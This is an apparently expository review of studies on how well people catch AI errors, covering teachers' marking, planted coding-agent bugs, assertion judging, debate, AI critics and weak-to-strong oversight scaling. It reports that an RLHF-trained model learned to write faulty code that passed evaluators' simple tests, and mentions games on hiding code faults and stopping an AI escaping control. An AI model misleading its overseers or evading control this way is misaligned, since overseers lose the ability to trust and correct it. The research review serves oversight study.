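Skilled people may fail to correct an error even when the check is easy. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a mark of 5 out of 10 on a student's exercise. A list showed which of the five parts of the answer were right. Some teachers saw an answer with four parts right, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. The others saw an answer with only one part right, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The researchers randomly told teachers that the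 mark came from a colleague or an AI system, and asked what mark they would give.

When the mark was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were on average about 1.4 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given the harsh mark, and about 1.6 points if they thought an AI system had. These raw averages differ by about 14 per cent. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated the increase at 0.3 points, or 22 per cent. When the mark was too lenient, the AI label made no significant difference.

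Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, a summary from one of the universities involved in the research, says teachers were less likely to correct the harsh mark, but the experiment measured how far their marks were from the fair one. The teachers who deferred most to the harsh AI mark were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or were confident with technology. The AI label had no clear effect on teachers who were older, had only a first degree, taught science and mathematics, or were less confident with technology. These comparisons are tentative because the uncertainty ranges for some groups overlap.

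Goulas and colleagues suggest that the teachers took harshness as a sign of competence in an AI system. But the researchers asked the teachers what they thought of the marker only after the teachers had chosen a mark, so some teachers may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

The AI label accounts for only a small part of the teachers' errors. The harsh mark was three points too low, and teachers who thought a colleague had given it were still 1.4 points from the fair mark. This work was easier to check than most real marking, and all of the teachers could presumably count four correct parts out of five and award two points for each. Some may have thought they shouldn't mark by a strict count, but Goulas and colleagues got similar results when they moved the fair mark up or down by a point.

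Some people who knew the relevant rule also missed the rigged calculator's errors. In the second experiment, more than half the students used the rule that two negatives make a positive on a later question. Yet 30 of the 72 who used the calculator for −9 × −7 showed no suspicion of its answer, −63. The comparison isn't exact, because the other 48 students did not rely on the calculator for that problem and may have been more confident.

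Pausing to think may get people to use the skills they have. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* compared students who used ChatGPT freely with students whose use of it included reflection. Those who used it freely accepted 62.4 per cent of its wrong recommendations, while those who reflected accepted 39.7 per cent. Both groups often followed its correct advice, so reflection did not just make students reject everything. These figures combine several categories of task, so the effect on arithmetic alone could be larger or smaller.

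### How much numeracy matters

LaCour and colleagues measured numeracy with 28 questions on topics such as percentages, fractions, decimals, simple algebra, graphs and probability. In the first two experiments, the students got about 14 right on average. Students with higher scores tended to be more suspicious in all three experiments, but their scores did not affect how often they used the calculator.

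Numeracy had a moderate effect. In the second experiment, each extra numeracy question a student got right raised the odds of suspicion by about 13 per cent. A student who got 4.5 more right than average (one standard deviation) would have had about 1.7 times the odds. For the division that came out at 1,240, this would raise the share who were suspicious from 15 per cent to perhaps 23 per cent. Putting a problem in a familiar setting raised the odds about eightfold, although that estimate has a wide margin of error.

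These results don't establish a minimum numeracy score for overseers, because LaCour and colleagues tested whether suspicion rose with numeracy, not whether it jumped at a certain score. The wrong answers they used could be caught with school mathematics, by checking the sign of a product, the effect of multiplying by a number below one, or the rough size of a quotient. An overseer who lacks these skills has little basis for doubting such answers. None of these experiments tested whether knowing more advanced mathematics would help overseers notice these errors.

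Reading the notation sometimes took more skill than noticing the error. LaCour and colleagues asked students to simplify −5.25², which is negative because the minus sign applies after the squaring. Only 7 of 120 students got it right in the second experiment, and all seven had above-average numeracy scores. The calculator worked properly on this problem. Most students correctly entered 5.25 × 5.25 but then left out the minus sign in their answer.

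## Whether people catch faulty code

People who receive a program from an AI system can run it, a check that the students with the rigged calculator lacked. But each run shows only what the program does with one input, so a fault can stay hidden until somebody tries an input that triggers it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how often this happens by having 36 people work with a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code.

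### A coding agent with planted faults

Each participant completed six short Python tasks, such as totalling members' bills or merging overlapping classes in a timetable. For each task, they asked the agent to write one function, and the agent put its code straight into the file. They could then read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent or reread the requirements. To move on, their code had to pass a set of automatic checks whose contents they couldn't see. The researchers had told them that these checks covered only basic functionality and didn't guarantee correct code.

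The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others it had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the checks. In the remaining two it failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. Every participant saw all three kinds of code, so the researchers could compare how the same person handled each. The tasks came in two rounds, with one task of each kind per round, and the order varied from person to person. Before the second round, participants saw how their first three programs had done.

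Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results, or 39 per cent. Someone who handed in whatever passed the checks would have fixed none. Participants readily dealt with the visible failures, but they had little choice, since they couldn't continue until the checks passed. The paper doesn't report how often the same people wrongly flagged correct code.

Programmers' confidence was a poor indicator of whether their code worked. In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants handed in a program with a silent defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when the defect was gone: 4.30 against 4.12 in the first round, and 4.22 against 3.94 in the second.

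### The ignored refund

One task was to work out each member's total from a list of charges, some approved, some refunded and some cancelled. An approved charge adds to the total, a refund reduces it, and a cancelled charge leaves it alone. The agent's code treated refunds like cancellations and ignored them. With some made-up amounts, the results look like this:

| Charges for one member | Correct total | Program's total |
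|---|---|---|
| $40 approved | $40 | $40 |
| $40 approved, $25 cancelled | $40 | $40 |
| $40 approved, $40 refunded | $0 | $40 |

Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the defect, because a program that gave the expected total the first time will give it again. An agent asked only vaguely to check its code could also miss the defect. Even a sensible test of a cancelled charge would pass, because the program handles cancellations correctly.

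To find the defect by testing, a participant had to think of trying a refund and know that a charge followed by an equal refund should come to zero. Designing that test required bookkeeping knowledge but no ability to read Python. Participants could also find the defect by reading the code, which required some Python. The defect was the easiest of the six silent ones, and nine of the 12 people who encountered it fixed it.

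Only one person in 12 fixed the silent defect in the timetable task. The program had to merge classes that overlapped in the same room, but the agent's code also merged back-to-back classes, such as one from nine to ten and another from ten to eleven. The defect was a single extra character in the Python code, which used "<=" instead of "<" to compare the next class's start time with the current one's end time.

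Anyone who has used a timetable knows that back-to-back classes don't overlap, so recognising this defect takes no more specialised knowledge than recognising the refund defect. Participants also spent longer on the timetable on average, 8.7 minutes against 6.1. The difference may be that refunds are an explicit part of a billing program, while people rarely think about one class starting exactly when another ends unless they are looking for errors. Experienced programmers learn to test such boundaries because "<" and "<=" are easy to confuse.

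### Where the checking stopped

Dissanayake and colleagues traced what participants did in each of the 71 tasks with a silent defect. In six tasks, participants relied on the required checks alone. In 23, they did something more, such as rerunning an example, but didn't target a particular risk. They examined a specific risk in 40 tasks, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that exposed the defect. In the other five, they looked into a plausible risk, but the wrong one.

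Participants did not always fix a defect when they had evidence of it. In five tasks, the participant had a result on the screen that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant. In four more, the participant recognised the defect but failed to fix it. Participants fixed the defect in the remaining 26 tasks where they had such evidence, and they fixed two further defects without a targeted test.

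Of the 43 failures, 34 happened because the participant never produced the evidence she needed, and nine happened afterwards. Of the abilities that mattered in the chess games, these programmers were much worse at knowing what to check than at judging a result or making the repair. One participant who succeeded noticed that the supplied example never mixed capital and small letters, although the program was required to treat them the same. The program failed as soon as the participant tried a mixture.

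Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (28 per cent) and 18 of 35 in the second (51 per cent). They recognised the defect in 31 per cent of tasks in the first round and 54 per cent in the second. Both gains remained after the researchers allowed for some tasks being harder than others. The rate of extra checking did not increase: it was about 92 per cent in the first round and 91 per cent in the second.

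Participants may have improved partly because they learned that the tasks could contain traps. One had expected to pass all three tasks in the first round, failed one, and concluded that there might be a trap in the questions. Programmers at work don't get a list of the defects they missed, and most of the code they receive has no deliberately planted faults. The first-round figure is probably the better guide to ordinary conditions, although even in that round two of every three programs had a fault.

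Seeing the agent fail may also have made people briefly more careful. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came between the failure and the defect. The second figure comes from just six people, so it would be unwise to base a training scheme on it.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time went to repairing the defect and testing the repair after they found it, so the difference doesn't mean that five more minutes on the other tasks would have led them to fix those defects too.

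### Judging a single line

Some researchers hope to spare overseers from reading whole programs by having AI systems write assertions, which are short statements that must be true when a function finishes. An assertion for a sorting function might require the output to be in ascending order. But the overseer still has to judge whether the assertion is right. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professional developers, to judge AI-written assertions. Each programmer saw ten functions with one assertion per function, and could assume that the functions were correct.

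The programmers rejected only 49 per cent of the incorrect assertions, and they also rejected 26 per cent of the correct ones. They were about equally confident in their right and wrong judgements.

The hardest case involved a function that returns the items two lists have in common, without repeats. If one list is 1, 1, 2 and the other is 1, 4, the answer should be a single 1. The incorrect assertion went through the first list and kept both copies of the 1, so it would have rejected the right answer. Only 10 per cent of the people who saw this assertion recognised that it was wrong, while 92 per cent of those who saw the correct one accepted it. People didn't need advanced programming to see the problem, but they did have to try a list with a repeated item.

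The experiment contained equal numbers of correct and incorrect assertions, which makes the programmers look better compared with someone who accepts everything. If only ten assertions in 100 were wrong, and people accepted correct assertions and rejected incorrect ones at the same rates as in the experiment, they would be right about 71 times, while someone who accepted everything would be right 90 times. People might reject fewer assertions if they knew that errors were rare, but they would probably also catch fewer errors.

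Plain-English explanations did not help overall. People were less accurate when an explanation left out one of the assertion's conditions than when it was exact, and these incomplete explanations made them more confident than having no explanation. People took 123 seconds on average when they caught an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds when they wrongly accepted one. This gap is much smaller than the one with the coding agent, and the comparison is cleaner because people had nothing to repair in this experiment.

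In a follow-up, ten more programmers thought aloud while they each judged five assertions. They found judging easiest when they could compare the assertion with the function's description piece by piece, for instance to spot a missing requirement. When they decided an assertion was wrong, they had usually found an input that broke it, often to confirm an earlier suspicion. In 12 of the 50 judgements they relied at least partly on a feeling that the line looked right or wrong, and seven of those 12 were mistaken.

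The incorrect assertions in this experiment would reject a correct result. Missing one is therefore closer to approving a bad test, as the expert reviewers of SWE-bench Verified did, than to approving a faulty program. A programmer who trusts a bad assertion may still end up with faulty code, because she may change a correct function to satisfy it.

### Programs that pass the easy tests

An older experiment raised the possibility that training makes faulty code harder to catch. Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards outputs that people rate highly. A model trained this way may learn to make the errors that people overlook. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in answers to reading questions and solutions to programming problems.

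Ten university students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, judged the programs. They had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved its problem, and could run it and write tests. They earned more money for correct, confident decisions. In a trial run, the students had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, as a substitute for human approval.

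The students wrongly approved 29.6 per cent of the model's faulty programs before this training and 47.9 per cent after it. The model had barely improved at solving the problems. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't making less effort.

The trained model's faulty programs were more tangled, with fewer separate helper functions, so the students found them hard to read and relied more on tests. But the model had learned to pass that sort of test. One of its programs passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the problem's full set. A program from before the training was easier to reject because it failed the first test its judge tried, even though it passed 58.3 per cent of the full set.

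These results are now mainly of historical interest because the model was small and dates from 2024 or earlier, and other researchers have challenged the experiment. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reported major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to exploit. They corrected the problems in one of the experiments, reran it and found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people.

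The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary training has this effect. It is probably less damaging to the narrower conclusion that programmers who check code with two or three simple tests will approve many faulty programs that pass such tests. The students mistook those programs for correct ones, however the model came to write them. Wen and colleagues did not vary the judges' skill, and said it would be worth studying how more or less capable people would do.

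### What people say they do

Interviews suggest that experienced professionals take many of the same shortcuts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents for work at least once a week. Thirteen had seven or more years of programming experience. Several treated passing tests as proof that the code was right, and many skimmed the agent's summaries and output for anything odd. Some judged the agent's work by its plan, assuming it had followed the plan.

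One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had read every line and thought the code "looked legit". Another admitted to trusting the model when it used an unfamiliar library because they had no way to check it. These developers had plenty of programming experience, but some of it didn't apply to the code they were checking.

One developer was more careful, reading and approving every line of code that belonged to a larger system, because colleagues would make decisions based on how it worked. Others let the agent "run wild" on prototypes and kept careful review for products. The interviews can't establish how often people do any of this or how many faults they miss. Of the 17 people interviewed, 12 worked at the same company. Dhanorkar and colleagues chose heavy users at well-resourced firms, and expected less experienced people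 to have a harder time.

*Beyond Correctness* (Shakiba and Chaffey, 2026) analysed journals in which 145 first-year software engineering students recorded 962 exchanges with AI tools. The students described intervening 172 times. In 74.4 per cent of these interventions, the student complained that the output didn't suit the task, for example because it was too generic or too complicated. Only 16.9 per cent involved an error in the output.

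The journals are weak evidence that novices notice poor fit but miss mistakes. The course was mostly about requirements, interface design and low-code tools, where a suitable answer matters more than a correct calculation. The journals also contain only the problems that students noticed and chose to report, so they can't give a detection rate. A fault that a student overlooked would appear as a satisfactory answer.

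*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) covers a much larger group, 917 students who worked with code containing small planted bugs. Of their 2,636 sessions, 89.57 per cent were successful. This figure is not a detection rate either, because a student may finish with a working program without recognising the planted bug. Comparing it with the 39 per cent in the coding-agent experiment could wrongly suggest that students are better than programmers at catching faulty code.

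People's ratings of their own checking are somewhat useful for comparing the same person's work on different occasions. In the coding-agent experiment, participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked. Sixteen people fixed one of their two silent defects and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost a point higher, out of five, on the one they fixed. But people who generally rated themselves highly did not spend more time or run more tests than those who gave themselves low ratings. An employer therefore can't identify the more careful of two overseers by asking each how careful they are.

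### How much experience helps

In the same experiment, people with more Python skill fixed more silent defects. Self-described beginners fixed 16.7 per cent, intermediate programmers 39.1 per cent and advanced programmers 57.1 per cent. The difference is large, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, with two silent defects each. The beginners fixed two of their 12 defects, and fixing one more would have raised their rate to 25 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so practice at delegating work apparently doesn't make up for weaker Python skills.

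Kaufman and colleagues, by contrast, found no evidence that accuracy depended on programming experience, Python skill, practice at writing assertions or use of language models. They had about 700 judgements, ten times the number of silent defects in the other experiment, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain the result. However, most of their participants had one to ten years of experience and at least moderate Python skills, and an effect would be harder to detect in such a similar group.

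The tasks also differed. People with the coding agent could invent tests, run them and change the code, which gave the better programmers more ways to use what they knew. People judging assertions had to compare a dense line of logic with a function. Experience may help more with thinking of a good test than with reading one awkward line correctly, but neither experiment was designed to find out.

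Success depended at least as much on the defect as on the person's skill, ranging from 8 to 75 per cent across the six defects and from 17 to 57 per cent across the three skill levels. Dissanayake and colleagues don't report how each skill group did on each defect, so their figures don't show whether the advanced programmers were the ones who thought of trying a refund or did better on all the defects. That breakdown would matter to an employer, because if beginners can find the refund defect but not the timetable one, they could safely check some kinds of code alone.

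In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Diomidis Spinellis (2026), who writes about software engineering, thinks junior programmers are most at risk. Spinellis points out that someone who changes unfamiliar code by hand has to understand it or the change won't work, but a reviewer can approve an AI system's change that passes all the tests when she only thinks she understands it. Like Osano, Spinellis adds that people with little competence tend to overestimate it. This partly fits an industry survey cited in *Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), in which less experienced developers reported both the greatest productivity gains from AI and the most difficulty reviewing its code.

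The coding-agent experiment supports part of the argument, since the less experienced participants missed more defects without being correspondingly less confident. But the advanced programmers left 43 per cent of the silent defects in place. Replacing every beginner with an expert would catch many more faults but still leave a serious problem.

Many controlled experiments on ordinary code review hold the defects fixed and vary how the review is done, so they don't measure how much a reviewer's experience helps. *First Come First Served* (2022) describes an experiment in which reviewers read a change to five files without knowing that two contained planted defects. The researchers switched the order of the files to see whether people overlook a defect that comes last. Other experiments, listed in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), tested whether showing reviewers earlier comments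 or turning reviewing into a game helps. In the game experiment, 183 students did five reviews each, and the game had no effect on the quality of the reviews.

Familiarity with the code differs from general experience. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021), which examined reviews of Google's Chromium OS operating system, measured developers' experience by their familiarity with that project and warned that another measure might give different results. A programmer with 15 years of Python may know less about a company's billing system than a junior colleague who has worked on it since January. The newer experiments used short, self-contained functions that gave nobody this advantage, so these experiments probably understate how much knowing the system helps, especially when a fault comes from two parts that don't fit together.

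Time is also hard to separate from skill. Ray Panko's advice to inspect no more than about 100 lines of code an hour implies that an overseer who has an hour to check 1,000 lines will miss faults however skilled she is. But the students in the RLHF experiment used over nine of their ten minutes and still approved many bad programs, because they spent the time on the wrong tests. More time helps an overseer who can think of something else useful to check.

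None of these experiments shows a threshold, a level of skill below which people catch almost nothing and above which they do well. In the coding-agent experiment, success seems to rise gradually across the three skill groups, but so few groups, based on people's ratings of themselves, could easily hide a jump. The researchers also excluded anyone below the most obvious minimum level of skill. The programmers who judged assertions had to be able to read Python, the students who judged the RLHF programs were experienced in it, and everybody who worked with the coding agent first had to complete a small programming exercise without its help.

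## Whether AI advisors can make up for missing skill

The programmers in the code experiments could all read Python, but they missed many faults. An employer who can't find more skilled overseers could give the ones she has an AI advisor. The advice is worth having if it makes them more accurate than they were alone. But keeping the overseers makes sense only if they and the advisor together are also more accurate than the AI system alone. Otherwise the employer could accept all of the system's output and save the overseers' time.

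### The first sandwiching experiment

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave people hard multiple-choice questions and an unreliable AI assistant to chat with. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional practice exams, and QuALITY, a reading test based on stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little time to read the story.

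Five people worked on each set, answering 100 questions with the assistant and a different 100 without it. Bowman and colleagues then dropped one person from each group for being too good. Working alone, these two had scored 84 per cent on the exams and 89 per cent on the stories, well above the assistant, so they did not lack the skill it was supposed to supply. The average scores of the others were:

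| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, answering directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, or readers with unlimited time (estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the assistant did much better than either people alone or the model alone. The conditions were easier than in real oversight, because participants saw the right answer after each question and could learn which ways of questioning the assistant worked. They don't seem to have learned much from this, since their accuracy hardly changed between the first and second halves of the work.

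Participants came to trust the assistant's facts but not its long chains of reasoning, and least of all its arithmetic. One noted that it could do calculus but was poor at sums. When a participant corrected a mistake, the assistant continued from the correction, but it also accepted wrong corrections. For the stories, participants asked for a quotation and searched the text for it, which required only reading. The exam questions came with no text to search, and participants sometimes accepted confident false claims because they knew too little about the subject.

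### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the transcripts and suggested a less encouraging explanation for part of the gain: participants may have answered the exam questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the others. On these questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong, and they did best when they sent none. The pattern is only suggestive, because harder questions could also have led to longer conversations. It did not appear for the stories, where participants could not have known the answers beforehand.

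A rough calculation shows how much this strategy could achieve. Suppose a participant knows 43 per cent of the answers and guesses among four choices on the rest. Alone, she will score about 57 per cent, as the participants did. If she takes the model's answer whenever she doesn't know, and the model is right on 57 per cent of those questions, she will score about 76 per cent. Participants with the model actually scored 75.4 per cent. The close match is partly luck, because questions that people can't answer are probably harder for the model too. Still, participants could gain this much without catching any errors by questioning the model.

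The strategy depends on people knowing things that the model gets wrong, so it does not replace the overseer's skill. It also becomes less useful as models improve. With a model that is right 95 per cent of the time, the same participant would raise the score to about 97 per cent and would have no way to find the remaining errors.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, using questions with two possible answers. In the first, 192 people chatted with an older model, GPT-3.5, which scored 75 per cent on its own. People who only chatted with it scored 69 per cent, significantly worse than if they had accepted all its answers. People who also read its arguments for both answers scored 73 per cent, not significantly different from the model's score.

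People had much more time in the second experiment. In it, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question, knew that it was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check that answer.

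The people with the list were right 73 per cent of the time and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4's answers were right 75 per cent of the time. After about 16 hours of research each, participants were on average no more accurate than someone who accepted every GPT-4 answer.

The research even made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers, although less so than in its right ones. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and had taken this as a sign that it was correct. Specialists later reviewed the lists for the 12 questions GPT-4 had got wrong and thought that, on average, 39 per cent of the points would have led a non-expert towards the right answer. But participants had to work out which points were worth following, and that takes some knowledge of the subject.

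These subjects are harder to check than a column of figures. Recchia and colleagues also warn that their results apply only to the simple methods they tried. An overseer who can confirm an advisor's warning in a few seconds may do much better.

### Debates about a story the judge has not read

Debate is a more elaborate method. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested it with people in every role. In each debate, two debaters read a science fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted, which averaged 3.5 per cent of the story. Many of the debaters came from New York University's debating team.

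For comparison, other judges heard from a single advisor, whom they could question. The advisor argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. Judges were right in 84 per cent of the debates and 74 per cent of the single-advisor sessions.

Debate gave no detectable advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human experts. Judges scored 78 per cent with debate and 80 per cent with one-sided advice. This was largely because GPT-4 argued unconvincingly for wrong answers. With one-sided advice, judges were right 87 per cent of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74 per cent when it argued for the right one. Human advisors who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge in 40 per cent of sessions.

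Judges differed in ability even though nobody needed specialist knowledge. The best two were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged, and everyone in the better half scored at least 90 per cent. In 46 per cent of the mistakes judges made in debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 38 per cent, the judge had overlooked a clear argument, and in a third, the judge had ended the debate too early. Some mistakes had more than one of these causes. A rule against stopping early could prevent some mistakes without making judges more skilled.

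Better AI debaters did help human judges in a later experiment. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4-Turbo and selected the most persuasive of 16 drafts of each argument. Human judges scored 88 per cent with debate, 78 per cent with one-sided advice and 60 per cent with no advice. With debate, they did nearly as well as people who can read the story at leisure, who score about 89 per cent or a little more.

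Khan and colleagues also tested AI models as judges. As the advisors became more persuasive, these judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate with one-sided advice. More capable judges did better whichever debaters they heard. The human judges had also shown some ability, because the researchers trained 30 people and kept the 21 who agreed best with one another and explained their decisions well.

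In both experiments the judges lacked information rather than skill, as Khan and colleagues acknowledged. A judge who has not read a story can still understand any sentence from it. Someone who has never programmed lacks skill as well as information, and these experiments don't show whether a debate would help them.

The judges also had evidence that the debaters could not fake, because software confirmed that each quotation matched the story. Khan and colleagues expected that without this check, a lying debater could have invented a different plot. In a dispute about code, a test result that neither debater can alter might serve the same purpose.

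Debate gave a smaller improvement when judges already had opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical views, to judge claims about the disease. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent after a debate between two copies of GPT-4o, but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent after one-sided advice. Most of debate's advantage came from the people with mainstream views, who scored 71.1 per cent with debate and about 56 per cent with one-sided advice. The sceptics scored 69.0 per cent with debate and 64.3 per cent with one-sided advice, a difference that could be due to chance.

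When a single advisor argued against the right answer, judges who had started with that answer kept it only 49 per cent of the time, while judges who had started with the wrong answer switched 75 per cent of the time when the advisor argued for the right one. Judges could therefore tell good arguments from bad ones to some extent, but not well enough to rely safely on a single persuasive advisor. AI judges that imitated people with various backgrounds and beliefs scored 78.5 per cent after the same kind of debate, which casts doubt on how much the human judges added.

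All three debate experiments compared debate with an advisor who was wrong half the time by design, so someone who always accepted the advisor's answer would have scored 50 per cent. Ordinary AI systems choose their own answers and are usually right much more often than that. If an AI system is right 90 per cent of the time, a judge who scores 88 per cent with the help of a debate would have done better by accepting the system's answers. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method helped human judges do better than they would with a leading model that chose its own answer.

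### A critic for code reviewers

AI advisors have a stronger record at finding faults in code. OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to write comments pointing out errors in ChatGPT's answers. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested it on Python code in which paid contractors had planted subtle bugs. Other contractors from the same pool reviewed the code by hand. They reported a median of five years' Python experience and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. They could run the code and consult reference manuals.

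CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the planted bugs than these reviewers did. The contractors had tried to choose bugs that an AI critic missed at least once in three attempts, so the test did not favour the models. On code with ChatGPT's own errors, raters preferred the AI critiques to the human ones 63 per cent of the time.

One program was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir". It checked whether the file's location began with those characters. CriticGPT's comment explained that a folder with a similar name could get past the check. For example, a file in "/safedir_old" would pass. Someone who knows very little Python could see the problem after reading the comment, because she would only have to compare two names.

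The AI critics also reported bugs that did not exist. Longer critiques tended to include more real bugs but also more false ones. When contractors edited CriticGPT's comments, the resulting reviews caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false ones. These reviews were also more complete than those by contractors working alone. The contractors often deleted comments and less often added their own, so much of their contribution was rejecting false warnings.

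Rejecting a false warning about code takes some programming skill. All the reviewers had this skill, and McAleese and colleagues did not test whether beginners could tell real bugs from invented ones. The code in both sets of tests contained known bugs, so the results also don't show how often a critic would persuade people to reject a correct program.

McAleese and colleagues thought the contractors did worse than the models mainly because the contractors wrote shorter reviews. They ranked gaps in the contractors' knowledge, for example of particular Python libraries, second and the difficulty of the bugs third. If that is right, the critic's greatest benefit was thoroughness. An advisor can supply thoroughness more easily than the judgement needed to tell whether its own comments are true.

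### Adopting good advice and overriding bad advice

Advice can make people more accurate by giving them right answers they wouldn't have found, or by helping them reject wrong ones. An employer could get the first benefit without those people by accepting the AI's answers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tried to separate these two effects. They collected 1,886 questions on general and specialist knowledge, long texts and detecting deception, and put them to GPT-5-mini and to more than 420 people without special expertise. GPT-5-mini answered 68.9 per cent of the main test questions correctly, while the majority answer from several people was correct on 49.9 per cent.

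Xu and colleagues first used the people's answer only where the AI seemed unsure and the people seemed confident. Accuracy rose to 69.3 per cent, a gain far too small to distinguish from chance in this study. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9 per cent of the questions, so someone who always knew which to believe could have reached about 78 per cent. The AI's confidence did not identify those questions, because the AI was often as confident when wrong as when right.

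The researchers then showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, but only for questions on which the model was least confident. On the 122 such questions used in the test, people's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, just above the model's own 37.7 per cent.

Most of this gain came from adopting correct suggestions. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the AI had answered correctly (eight more right answers out of 46) and by 5.3 points on those it had answered wrongly (four more out of 76). The smaller gain could be chance. The sample is too small to rule out a modest ability to override the AI, and experts might do so more often.

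People tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was right. Wrong suggestions were especially harmful on tedious questions, where people used them as a shortcut. The same problem may arise with spreadsheets and long programs, which are often tedious to check.

In a third arrangement, GPT-5-mini broke each question into about nine smaller ones and left people to answer those it was unsure of. On the difficult questions, this raised accuracy by 25 points for the long stories but produced no right answers for deception. Some of the deception questions asked whether an AI system in a conversation was behaving suspiciously. GPT-5-mini divided the conversation by topic, for example into questions about gardening advice, and left out the question about the system's behaviour. None of the questions people answered could have revealed the deception. An overseer who lets an advisor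 choose what she looks at needs some way to notice when it has left out the main point.

### Weak models overseeing strong ones

Experiments with people can't easily show what happens as the skill gap widens, because each step would need new participants or new tasks. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied this using AI models as both the overseers and the systems being overseen. A company faces a similar gap when it uses an older, trusted model to advise its staff about a newer one, but the paper's results don't measure how well people would do as overseers.

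Engels and colleagues used Elo ratings, the system used to rate chess players. If an overseer has rating G and its opponent has rating H, the overseer's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400)). An overseer with the same rating as its opponent therefore has a 50 per cent chance of winning, and one rated 400 points lower has about a 9 per cent chance.

Each model had one rating for general ability and others for its skill in particular oversight games. Engels and colleagues proposed that skill in a game depends on general ability, g, in three stages:

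- Below some level g₁, the model can't play sensibly, and its game rating stays at a floor.
- Between g₁ and a higher level g₂, its game rating is the floor plus α(g − g₁), where α is the number of game points gained for each point of general ability.
- Above g₂, the rating stays at a ceiling, because further ability no longer helps. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses, for example, will always draw.

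The value of α can shrink or widen the gap between two models. If α is one half for both and they start from the same floor, a gap of 400 points in general ability becomes 200 points in the game, and the weaker model wins about 24 per cent of the time.

The floor is a more precise version of baseline competence. Engels and colleagues found all three stages in a simple game in which players take turns counting upwards and race to say "21". But in their estimates for oversight, they assume that every model is on the sloping part of the curve, so the estimates don't show how much ability an overseer needs to be useful.

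The estimates cover four games, each with a gap of 400 points in general ability. The overseer's chance of success was 51.7 per cent when judging debates and 13.5 per cent in Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden enemy. It was 10.0 per cent when looking for deliberately hidden faults in code and 9.4 per cent in a role-play about stopping an AI system from escaping its developer's control. The debate result is the least impressive of the four once guessing is taken into account, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. The overseer's chance of success generally fell further as the gap widened.

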